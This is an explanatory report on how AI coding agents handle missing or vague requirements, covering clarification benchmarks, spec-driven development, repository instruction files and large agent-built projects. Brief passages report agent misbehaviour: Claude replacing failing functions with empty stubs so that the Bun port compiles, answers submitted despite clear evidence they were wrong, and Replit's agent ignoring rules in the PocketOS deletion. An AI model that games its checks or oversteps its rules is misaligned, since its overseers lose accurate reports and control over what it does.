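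## Do agents notice what is missing, and does asking help?

Several research groups have taken tasks with a known right answer, removed part of the description, and measured how much worse agents do. They ran these experiments because developers rarely run the same task twice, so logs of real sessions can't show how an agent would have done with a fuller description. In most of the experiments, another language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

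### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent plays the freelancer and starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. Before writing any code, it questions a simulated client, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. A second copy of Luna checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent decides when to stop asking, with no fixed limit on questions.

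The researchers then continue from the finished conversation in two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software without further help, and a task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers roughly five questions about what the client wants, and another copy of Luna grades the answers. The runs must be separate because a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund would alert the agent to a rule it had overlooked.

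Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63, and GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39. The 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 58% to 76%, so the order at the top is uncertain.

To find out how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues had Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash attempt the same 100 tasks under two more conditions, one with no client contact and one with the complete requirements from the start.

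| What the agent had | Luna: tasks passed | Luna: understanding | Flash: tasks passed | Flash: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No client contact | 6% | 41.4% | 5% | 35.1% |
| Answers to its own questions | 49% | 71.8% | 39% | 73.2% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% | 71% | 96.2% |

Luna failed 94 tasks without client contact and 25 with complete requirements, so missing information accounts for roughly three quarters of the original failures (69 of 94). The share is similar for Flash (66 of 95). Asking questions achieved 62% of the possible gain for Luna and 52% for Flash. Luna still failed 51 tasks after asking, and about half of those failures would disappear with complete requirements. These are differences between totals, and a task can pass in one run and fail in the next by chance, so we can't use them to determine why any particular task failed.

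Even with complete requirements, Luna scored 93.1% for understanding, so some of the remaining failures probably began with a misreading rather than a coding error. Small error rates also cause many failures because software passes only if it meets every requirement. Luna's software met about 93% of the individual requirements when it had the complete set. If errors were independent, software with five requirements would meet all of them about 70% of the time, close to the 75% Luna achieved.

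The software would probably be more useful to a real client than the 6% figure suggests. An automatic test has to start the program and read its output, so it depends on particular commands, field names and error codes. An agent that never speaks to the client has to find these in the files or guess them. A person might accept a program whose output column had a different name. Even without client contact, Luna's software met about 37% of the individual requirements.

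Agents also stopped asking early. On average, the client had fully disclosed between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of the conversation, depending on the model. Disclosure was low partly because the client was instructed to answer the agent's questions without volunteering unrelated requirements and, if asked for the whole specification, to ask which part to discuss first. A human client would probably mention more unprompted.

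Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, models gave a wrong answer about it in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and an incomplete one in another 2.4% to 14.9%. For Astra, the figures were 3.2% and 2.4%. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, each model gave a correct explanation but wrote an implementation that failed. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed historical data but accept an empty history. However, its code first converted whatever it received into a list, so the program accepted an invalid empty dictionary as a valid empty list.

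The simulated client has a complete written specification and doesn't change its mind, whereas a real client may not know that they dislike something until they see it. The simulated client is also unreliable in ways that a person might not be. The checking model sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 replies, and more than half of those sent back contained an error.

The comparison included only two models, the cheapest of the nine, at about ten cents a task compared with $5.39 for Astra. Astra never attempted the tasks with complete requirements, so we don't know how many of its 33 failures were due to missing information. It also extracted the benchmark's requirements from the real conversations and worked with people on the tests and reference solutions. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency, but Astra may still have had an advantage with requirements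 it had formulated itself. Eight of the 14 researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in how well agents can replace freelancers. The group has published the tasks and tests, so others can repeat the experiment.

### Will an agent ask without being told to?

SWE-Clar tells agents to ask about missing details, so its results don't show whether agents would notice the gaps on their own. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and feature requests in Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a summary that described the general problem but left out what an agent would need to solve it. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the six models tested almost never asked any.

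The researchers then gave the models a mixture of full reports and summaries, along with an instruction about asking questions. The mildest version told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that its success depended on having all the details. An agent could err by failing to ask about a summary or by asking about a report that was already complete.

| Model | Mild instruction: failed to ask | Mild instruction: asked needlessly | Strong instruction: failed to ask | Strong instruction: asked needlessly |
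|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the strong instruction. Llama started asking about almost everything, whether or not the report was complete. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen never asked at all. The gaps should have been easy to see, because the summaries kept on average only about 18% of the words in the full reports. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that asked later would count as not asking.

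In another experiment, the prompt included a warning that the user was holding back details and an instruction to ask for them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama reached 54% of its own. The 89% isn't comparable with Luna's 62% in SWE-Clar, because it is a share of the full-information score and the 62% is a share of the gap between two scores. Luna's figure would be 65% if calculated the same way as Claude's, but the tasks are also very different.

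The models in Ambig-SWE date from 2024 and 2025. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on gaps that are harder to spot. Human experts planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them changes to large codebases and half database queries. A database task might be to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". A programming ticket might contain two rules that can't both hold.

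Many of these gaps become apparent only when the agent explores its environment. In the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The agent asks questions through a tool that simulates a colleague. If a question targets a planted gap, the tool supplies the missing fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

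The scores below show how often a model passed a task within three attempts, first when it was given all the missing facts and then when it could only ask for them.

| Model | Database: facts supplied | Database: had to ask | Programming: facts supplied | Programming: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
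| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The newer GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing facts. Its programming score is by far the highest, but Trinh and colleagues don't report its scores with the facts supplied, so we can't tell how much the missing facts lowered them.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, although a task had nearly four gaps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 asked almost five per programming task, but only about a quarter targeted a gap. Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a question. In eight of 20 failed database attempts in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or invented facts, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked.

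These HiL-Bench scores measure how agents perform when shared context can't fill the gaps in a request, not how often they fail on ordinary vague requests. The designers rejected any gap that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed operation three times, and kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, studied many requirements that models meet without being told. The two findings are compatible, and models' ability to meet unstated requirements may partly explain their failures on HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much general engineering practice that they guess confidently even when the project needs something else.

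### What a question costs

An agent that asks about everything is no use either, because answering fifty questions can take longer than writing the program. Suppose an agent's default is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* minutes of rework, and the user needs *c* minutes to deal with a question. If the user can answer it with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile when

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

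Suppose the user can certainly answer a question in two minutes, and a wrong guess would waste an hour. If the agent's default is right 90% of the time, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At 99%, guessing wastes only 36 seconds on average, so the agent should go ahead. But if a mistake would waste a 40-hour week, the agent should ask even at 99.9%. An agent should therefore need more confidence to delete a database without asking than to choose a variable name.

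The agent has to estimate these quantities itself, and an agent that is too confident in its defaults will ask too few questions. Each additional question probably also burdens the user more, as people tire and read less carefully. Making questions easier to answer can reduce this burden. TiCoder, a research tool, shows the user a proposed test to approve or reject.

Trinh and colleagues measure the balance with a score called Ask-F1. Precision (*P*) is the share of an agent's questions that target a gap, recall (*R*) is the share of gaps it resolves, and the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. No model did well on both measures across the two kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks and 29.9% on the programming tasks. The score weights every gap equally,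 though in real work a missing rule about customers' money matters more than a missing colour.

They also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Its reward rose by 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and fell by 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At those rates, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a gap, and a bonus for the total share of gaps found lowers this threshold. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more of the tasks it hadn't seen. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other kind. How well a model asks thus depends partly on what its training rewards, and a model rewarded only for finished tasks gets no credit for pointing out that it lacks information.

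A question is useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) gives the example of asking for the internal state of a cache manager. Most people who report a bug don't know that, but they can say what URL appears in the error message. When the researchers removed selected kinds of information from bug reports and feature requests, the success rate of an open model, Seed OSS 36B, fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error appeared to matter most, followed by advice on how to implement the change. A statement of the expected behaviour appeared to matter less, though the margins of error overlap. This order makes sense for repairs, where the agent has to locate a fault in existing code, but it would be a poor guide to building new software, as in SWE-Clar, where there may be no error to report and expected behaviour is most of what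 the client has to supply.

Asking more questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse, because the answers added irrelevant material to what the agent had to read. The researchers trained a small model to ask only questions that were both relevant and answerable. It asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the success rate was 36.8% with either model's questions. GPT-5 also played the user in this experiment, and a question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer. A human user may know more than the report says, or may have forgotten some of it.

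An agent can also avoid questions by looking for the answers first. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, but they obtained almost the same amount of new information. Claude searched the code before asking, while Qwen began with questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the project. In HiL-Bench, the same kind of search also revealed gaps, so searching first can prompt useful questions as well as prevent needless ones.

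The number of interruptions matters as well as the number of questions. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 vague versions of 750 programming exercises by removing the goal or a technical constraint, or by replacing a precise term with a loose one. They told eleven agents to ask for clarification and gave them scripted answers. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen might ask about the data type and then, two turns later, about the sort order.

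ClarEval rewards this bundling because it counts turns, while HiL-Bench penalises it because its simulated colleague fills at most one gap per question. An agent's rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its rank on the other.

Li, Wu and Chang also measured how much the vague wording hurt the code. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the clarified exercises but only 9% of the vague ones. The success rate was lowest, at 6.7%, for exercises with loose terms. Human reviewers had checked that the vague versions couldn't be solved without making assumptions, so the 9% shows how rarely GPT-4o made the right assumptions, not how often everyday requests fail.

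### When requirements come out during the work

In most jobs, some questions come up only after work has begun. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version of SWE-Clar in which agents could keep questioning the client while writing the code. This made the results much worse. Luna passed 26 tasks instead of 49, and Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Their understanding scores fell by 13 and 22 percentage points.

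The researchers suggest that agents confused old assumptions with newer information as answers and code revisions accumulated. Alternatively, agents that can always ask later may put off their questions and never return to them. The result covers only the two cheapest models. In the real Upwork conversations, clients disclosed about 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request during the first quarter of the recorded period, so a conversation that ends before coding starts would capture many of them but not all.

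The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a client sees an early version and objects to it, which is the kind of feedback Brooker regards as essential. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer. A simulated user starts with an incomplete request, reviews the agent's plan, inspects its files, and reveals further requirements by asking for revisions. The user can therefore react to a mistake the agent didn't suspect, whereas in SWE-Clar the agent has to think of the question.

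*SWE-Together* (2026) uses 109 tasks reconstructed from 11,260 recorded coding sessions, with a simulated user that gives feedback as needed, based on the agent's progress. Stronger agents generally completed more tasks and needed fewer corrections. That could be because they make better guesses, write better code or both, and the number of corrections alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

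Missing requirements can do more damage when the agent has to build an entire project. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages into such tasks. The agent receives a product request averaging 276 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the full requirements document averages 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions while it builds the software.

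Claude Opus 4.8's software passed the most test cases, 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5's with 37.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements, 73.7% compared with 69.6%, so its slightly lower score wasn't due to asking less successfully. No model passed every test case on more than 13 of the 480 projects. This rate of complete success is lower than in SWE-Clar, but the models, projects and tests all differ, and the original projects average more than 35,000 lines of code.

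Peng and colleagues also tested how well agents used the requirements when they didn't have to ask for them. For 50 of the smaller projects, the agent started with both the short request and every answer the simulated user could have given. Four of the six models still did worse than they did with the original requirements document, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did not. Both texts were supposed to contain the same requirements, but the original presented them as a coherent description instead of a list of separate answers. The way the requirements were organised seems to have mattered for those four models.

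## Does writing more down beforehand help?

In spec-driven development, a programmer writes a document that answers an agent's questions in advance, and the agent builds from it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. Almost a fifth of those repositories come from one service that generates apps automatically, but the practice has still spread fast.

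In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels of spec-driven development. In spec-first work, a team writes a specification for one task and may then discard it. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and the agent generates the code from it, so the specification is their source code. All the approaches she found were at least spec-first, but many left open what should happen to the specification afterwards.

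Böckeler tried three tools in September 2025. Amazon's Kiro takes the user through three documents: requirements, a design and a task list. Each requirement has acceptance criteria in a fixed form, such as "given the list [1,2,3,2,4], when the user removes duplicates, then the result contains one 2." That criterion would rule out the drop-all reading, which removes both 2s, but the form doesn't prompt anyone to mention the order of the results. GitHub's Spec Kit has similar stages and adds a "constitution" of principles that apply to all the work. Tessl aims for spec-as-source, in which people maintain the specification and agents generate code to match it.

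She found the tools slow to evaluate, because a fair trial needs problems of several sizes and a careful review of every document along the way. Two of the three took even more work to introduce into an existing codebase. She still had many open questions and wanted to hear from people who had used the tools on real projects for some time. Agentic Software Engineering's online guide *Spec-Driven Development* reports that some of the tools generate long files that are hard to review, while others produce very unclear requirements.

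About eight months later, Böckeler discussed the subject on a Thoughtworks podcast with Laura Tacho of Amazon Web Services, which sells Kiro. A "spec" could still be anything from an elaborate prompt to 50 files. Both now put more weight on the workflow of planning, designing and building than on the document, and both assumed that agents help write the specification. Böckeler warned against making every developer follow the same workflow, since a small bug and a large new feature need different treatment. She also doubted that describing the functions alone is enough. In her experience, an agent given too vague an instruction may or may not add a database.

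### What people put in the documents

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Most of the toolmakers wanted a specification to state what the software should do, not how to build it. But a language model classified 77.6% of a sample of 1,000 specifications as containing implementation details. Three quarters of those named specifics such as functions, files or library versions.

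This partly supports Gonzalez, since people's instructions to agents do become more like code. But the developers had two reasons for adding these details. Some didn't trust the agent to work out a difficult part, and that reason will weaken as models improve. Others were supplying facts that the agent couldn't infer, such as how an internal system reports errors, and even a perfect programmer from outside the company would need those.

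Details also go out of date. If a specification sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes, and a developer later changes the code to 60, the next agent finds conflicting instructions. An automatic check may detect the conflict, but it can't determine which number the team wants. A specification may even contradict itself from the start. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a project that consists of a text specification and tests, with no code. After its release, a contributor noticed that three of the tests rounded down where the text called for rounding up.

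Careful reading would catch some of these problems, but most of the tool users interviewed read only parts of their specifications or had other agents review them. Gonzalez's doubt about how much thought goes into specification work is reasonable here. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three, and nobody has decided what the software should do.

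### Do the documents improve the results?

There is little direct evidence on whether writing more down beforehand helps. Most of the practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that after months of using specifications, it couldn't prove any improvement in its code. Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The earlier studies that Agarwal and colleagues list are mostly small, including one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students.

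Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging figures in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, such as completeness and freedom from ambiguity. In the top third of projects, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. Larger teams may both review more code and write better documents, so the documents may not have caused the difference. The results for the density of bugs and security flaws were mixed, and the researchers regard the associations as hypotheses for further study.

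InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports that a specification didn't help reviewers find more bugs and made them take longer, although it made them more confident when checking whether code had departed from what was agreed. Writing the specification first and then generating the code from it in a fresh step did change the outcome.

The benchmarks that withhold requirements give much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that information an agent lacks and can't guess is very valuable. But the benchmark designers already had that information. A team that adopts spec-driven development has to discover its requirements, write them down and keep them current, and no experiment has shown how often this takes less work than correcting the agent afterwards.

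Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from the developer having to decide what they want before handing over the work. They propose an experiment comparing agents that receive a specification, agents whose developer wrote one but withheld it, and agents whose developer didn't write one. If the first two groups did equally well, the agent wouldn't need the document, and a few minutes of planning might be just as good as writing one.

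### Instruction files for the whole repository

Many teams also keep a file of standing instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of every task. It might describe the project's layout, coding conventions and test commands. These files are easier to study than specifications for single tasks, because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the file.

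*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four combinations of agent and model with and without instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench, whose projects had no such files, and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Files the agents generated lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

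The generated files increased costs by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second. With the developers' files, the average cost of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.15 to $1.30. Costs rose partly because agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and searched more of the code, and they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Project overviews, which model providers recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

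In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller test with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects, though Claude was tested on only 15 of them. The agent was given either no context file, the full AGENTS.md with every task, or a set of pages it could consult when it chose. For two of the projects, those pages contained far more material than the original file.

| What the agent had | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6): runs passed | Codex (GPT-5.5): runs passed |
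|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within what chance could produce, but the test was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that the test would have detected even a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

Khatri looked at runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One example is debatable. The task required the program to renew a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. If the task description didn't say which approach the maintainers wanted, one more sentence might have been enough, though it would belong in that description and not in a file for the whole repository.

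Gloaguen and colleagues also left little for the developers' own files to add, because they had rewritten each of the 138 new tasks as a detailed description, averaging 212 words, to make sure it contained what the tests required. Without that detail, the tests would have been unfair. In both studies, the tests checked only how the code behaves, so a maintainer who wants new code to follow the project's conventions might value a file that makes no difference to the success rate.

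In one of Khatri's projects, the AGENTS.md file included a useful warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. These results cover only five tasks and could be chance, but they fit the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to include only specific instructions that the agent can't already find in the repository. Long files have another drawback, because the work on unstated requirements in prompts found that models follow each requirement less reliably when they have many to follow.

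### Intent that forms during the building

Everything so far assumes that the specifier knows what they want and only has to write it down. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that building changes what people specify. A limit in the implementation may force a change. For example, a programmer who stores a stack in a fixed-size array gives it a maximum depth that wasn't in the specification. An implementation may also suggest an improvement. If the programmer of a text editor uses an existing search routine that happens to support wildcards, the specifier may decide to offer them to users.

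Even the experts behind seL4 had to add restrictions from the implementation to their formal specification.

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) gives further reasons why nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from complete requirements. The people who commission a system usually don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the designers everything they do know. Many important facts emerge only while the system is being built. Parnas and Clements still advised teams to write documents as if the design had proceeded rationally, keep them up to date, and record which alternatives they rejected and why. OpenAI's SPEC.md, which came after the first working versions of Symphony, is partly such a document.

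The practitioners in the 2026 interviews describe the same thing. Some found that reading an agent's draft specification helped before any code existed, because it showed them what they hadn't decided yet. But their intent kept developing as they built, and those who started with only a vague idea sometimes made a prototype first.

Agents greatly reduce the time people spend on each attempt at a program. Suppose a detailed specification takes three hours to write and raises the chance that an attempt is acceptable from 40% to 80%. The average number of attempts needed then falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If each attempt takes a programmer two weeks, or 80 hours, the specification saves 100 hours. If an agent builds the program and a person spends one hour checking each attempt, the specification saves an hour and a quarter, less than it took to write. If proper checking takes five hours, it saves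 a little over six hours and is worth writing again. People also learn what they want from failed attempts, which this calculation leaves out and which is another reason to build early.

So the case for a long document now depends less on how much work it takes to build the software and more on how much work it takes to check it. An essay published by O'Reilly makes a similar point, though it is one writer's judgment, without measurements. Slow implementation used to expose ambiguities because a reviewer or tester would run into them, whereas an agent can turn a vague idea into a plausible system before anyone has agreed what it should do. The essay recommends short cycles and small releases, with more specification for work that is easy to define and test. For exploratory work, it recommends stating what must and must not happen and leaving the result open. It also advises teams to delete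 most of the design document once the code exists, keeping only what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety limits.

Even when code is easy to produce, people can react only to what they see in a first version. A prototype can show them infinite scroll where they wanted page buttons, but it won't show that the warehouse loses orders that arrive too close together, or that a page has a security flaw. If the agent is working on a live database, a mistake in the first attempt may also be impossible to undo. Facts and limits of this kind are worth writing down beforehand, even when everything visible can wait for a first version.

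### Sources, procedure and authority

Some of these limits concern the agent's conduct rather than the behaviour of the finished program. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that an instruction to an agent should settle four things, which they call contracts: what the task means, what evidence the agent may rely on, what procedure it may follow, and what it has authority to do.

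In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved the meeting. The first contract identifies the trip and requires arrival before the new meeting time. The second requires the agent to use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. The third sets out the steps, including how to release a reserved fare if something goes wrong. The fourth allows the agent to act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Even then, the agent may reserve a seat but not buy the ticket, however good the flight is.

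An action is permitted only if it satisfies all four contracts. Where the agent can't be certain, Armesto and Kolb require the probability that all four hold to reach a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. This is strict, because an agent that is 95% sure of each contract is only 81% sure of all four if they are independent. Armesto and Kolb add that a series of actions can be forbidden even if each one is permitted on its own, for example when the same person both drafts a payment and approves it.

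The PocketOS deletion shows why the distinction could matter. A rule that the agent may use only the credentials assigned to its task would have covered the case, even though Crane didn't know what the token could do. But the agent would have had to obey the rule, and Replit's agent ignored several clear ones. Armesto and Kolb suggest that access controls and approval queues could enforce some of the contracts, so those wouldn't depend on the agent's obedience.

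Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It outlines a test that would compare written contracts with giving the model more time to think, on tasks where one of the four things is missing. Both authors are executives at a company that develops such systems.

*Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) focuses more on who supplies the information. When an agent works for a team, the person prompting it often isn't the one who has the information it needs. The paper proposes a method in which a small group with different expertise writes down the intent of each change. Some members analyse it, and others write independent reviews before the group meets, so that they don't influence each other. One person then operates the agent that builds the software. The change isn't finished until the team has updated a shared record of the product, including the reasons for its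 decisions. In the warehouse example, the agent would find the reason for the two-second pause in this record.

The method lets the group's intent develop, because the group can go back to an earlier stage at any time. Its rule that the agent should ask about any decision the group left open is less convincing, because agents often don't notice that a decision is open.

Ni2, a software company with about 50 employees where Tacheny works, has used the method since early 2026. About ten people have started 19 changes with it, some still unfinished, and most describe the experience as positive. Tacheny and colleagues present this as a first, subjective evaluation. They are preparing a controlled experiment in which some groups of students will follow the method while others work as they like on the same software. It will measure how long each change takes and how closely the result matches the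 intended one. But Ni2 turned to the method because colleagues in Belgium and Canada each knew things about the product that the others didn't, and students who receive the same written problem may not have that difficulty.

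## Can tests or an existing program serve as the specification?

A team can avoid some of this writing if tests or an older program already record what the software should do. An agent can run either one and find out that a guess was wrong, which it can't do with prose.

### A library with no code

The whenwords project shows how well tests can work on a small job. Its creator, Drew Breunig (2026), describes it in *All You Need is Specs?*. The project specifies five functions that convert between timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". A developer who wants them gets about 500 lines of prose, 125 tests that each pair an input with the expected output, and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent. The prompt tells the agent to read the text, turn the tests into a test file for the chosen language, write the functions, and keep working until every test passes. Three of the tests conflicted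 with the text on rounding.

Claude did this in one attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash. He doesn't give the cost, but the job takes one short prompt. Success here means passing the tests, and three of the 125 tests contradicted the written rounding rule, so any program that passed them all broke the rule in those cases.

In *A Software Library with No Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) is astonished by how far agents can get with good tests that don't depend on a particular programming language. Breunig is more cautious about his own idea, which he thinks suits simple utilities that a developer installs once and forgets. He wouldn't build on a database made this way. SQLite, a small and widely used database, has 51,445 tests.

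One of his reasons is that changes become hard to check. A line added to the text to prevent a bug in the Elixir version might break the Ruby version, or the version a different agent writes. To cover four agents and 20 languages, the maintainer would have to build the library 80 times and run 10,000 tests after every edit. Support is also difficult, because each customer has a different program and the maintainer can't reproduce a customer's bug.

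Breunig would also want ordinary code where speed matters, as in a web browser, and where a project keeps issuing security fixes. Another advantage of shared code is that its users find and fix faults for each other. He expects that even a specification with an active community would keep a reference implementation, meaning one program that everybody treats as the model. People would consult that program wherever the text left something open, so code would still be part of the specification.

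### The C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, wanted to find the limit of what its Opus 4.6 model could do. He asked 16 agents without internet access to write a C compiler in Rust. In a short description, he asked for a compiler that optimises the code it produces, is compatible with GCC, supports several kinds of processor, and can compile the Linux kernel. He also specified a few points of the internal design but gave no detail on how to implement them.

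Existing compiler test suites provided most of the specification. Each agent picked a failing test, fixed the cause and merged its work with the others'. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding tools because, he writes, without a nearly perfect check "Claude will solve the wrong problem". When agents began to break old features while adding new ones, he built a stricter system of automatic tests to prevent it.

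The tests were no longer enough when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the script could switch some of the new compiler's files to GCC and try again, which narrowed down the fault. Different agents could then repair different files.

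A test suite contains right answers only for the cases somebody put into it, while a reference program such as GCC can supply the right answer for any C program. But no reference program exists for software that nobody has built before.

After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. The cost, about 20 cents a line, doesn't include Carlini's own time or the many years of work other people put into GCC and the test suites.

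The compiler still couldn't build every project, and its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were buggy. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relied on GCC to compile that code.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. It was written in the language Zig, and Zig programmers have to arrange to release memory themselves at every place where they use it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it.

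Sumner had agents translate the whole program, which was 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He wanted a mechanical translation that kept the same architecture and behaviour, so the old code was by far the largest part of what the agents received. They also received two other documents. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns, and Claude wrote a porting guide from the conversation. Agents then compiled a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.

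They needed the table because Rust programmers often have to write this information explicitly in the code, while Zig programmers can keep track of it themselves. The agents worked it out by tracing how the old code used each field. So even half a million lines of working code didn't explicitly include everything the new version required.

Three kinds of check followed:

- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and agents worked through them.
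- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They didn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their only job was to find reasons why it would fail.
- Bun's own test suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language of the program it tests, so the team could run it unchanged on the new version. On Linux, it makes almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Even so, a short instruction could go wrong. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. This satisfied the wording of his request but not its purpose. He responded by changing the reviewers' instructions, not by repairing the code by hand. The new instructions had them reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

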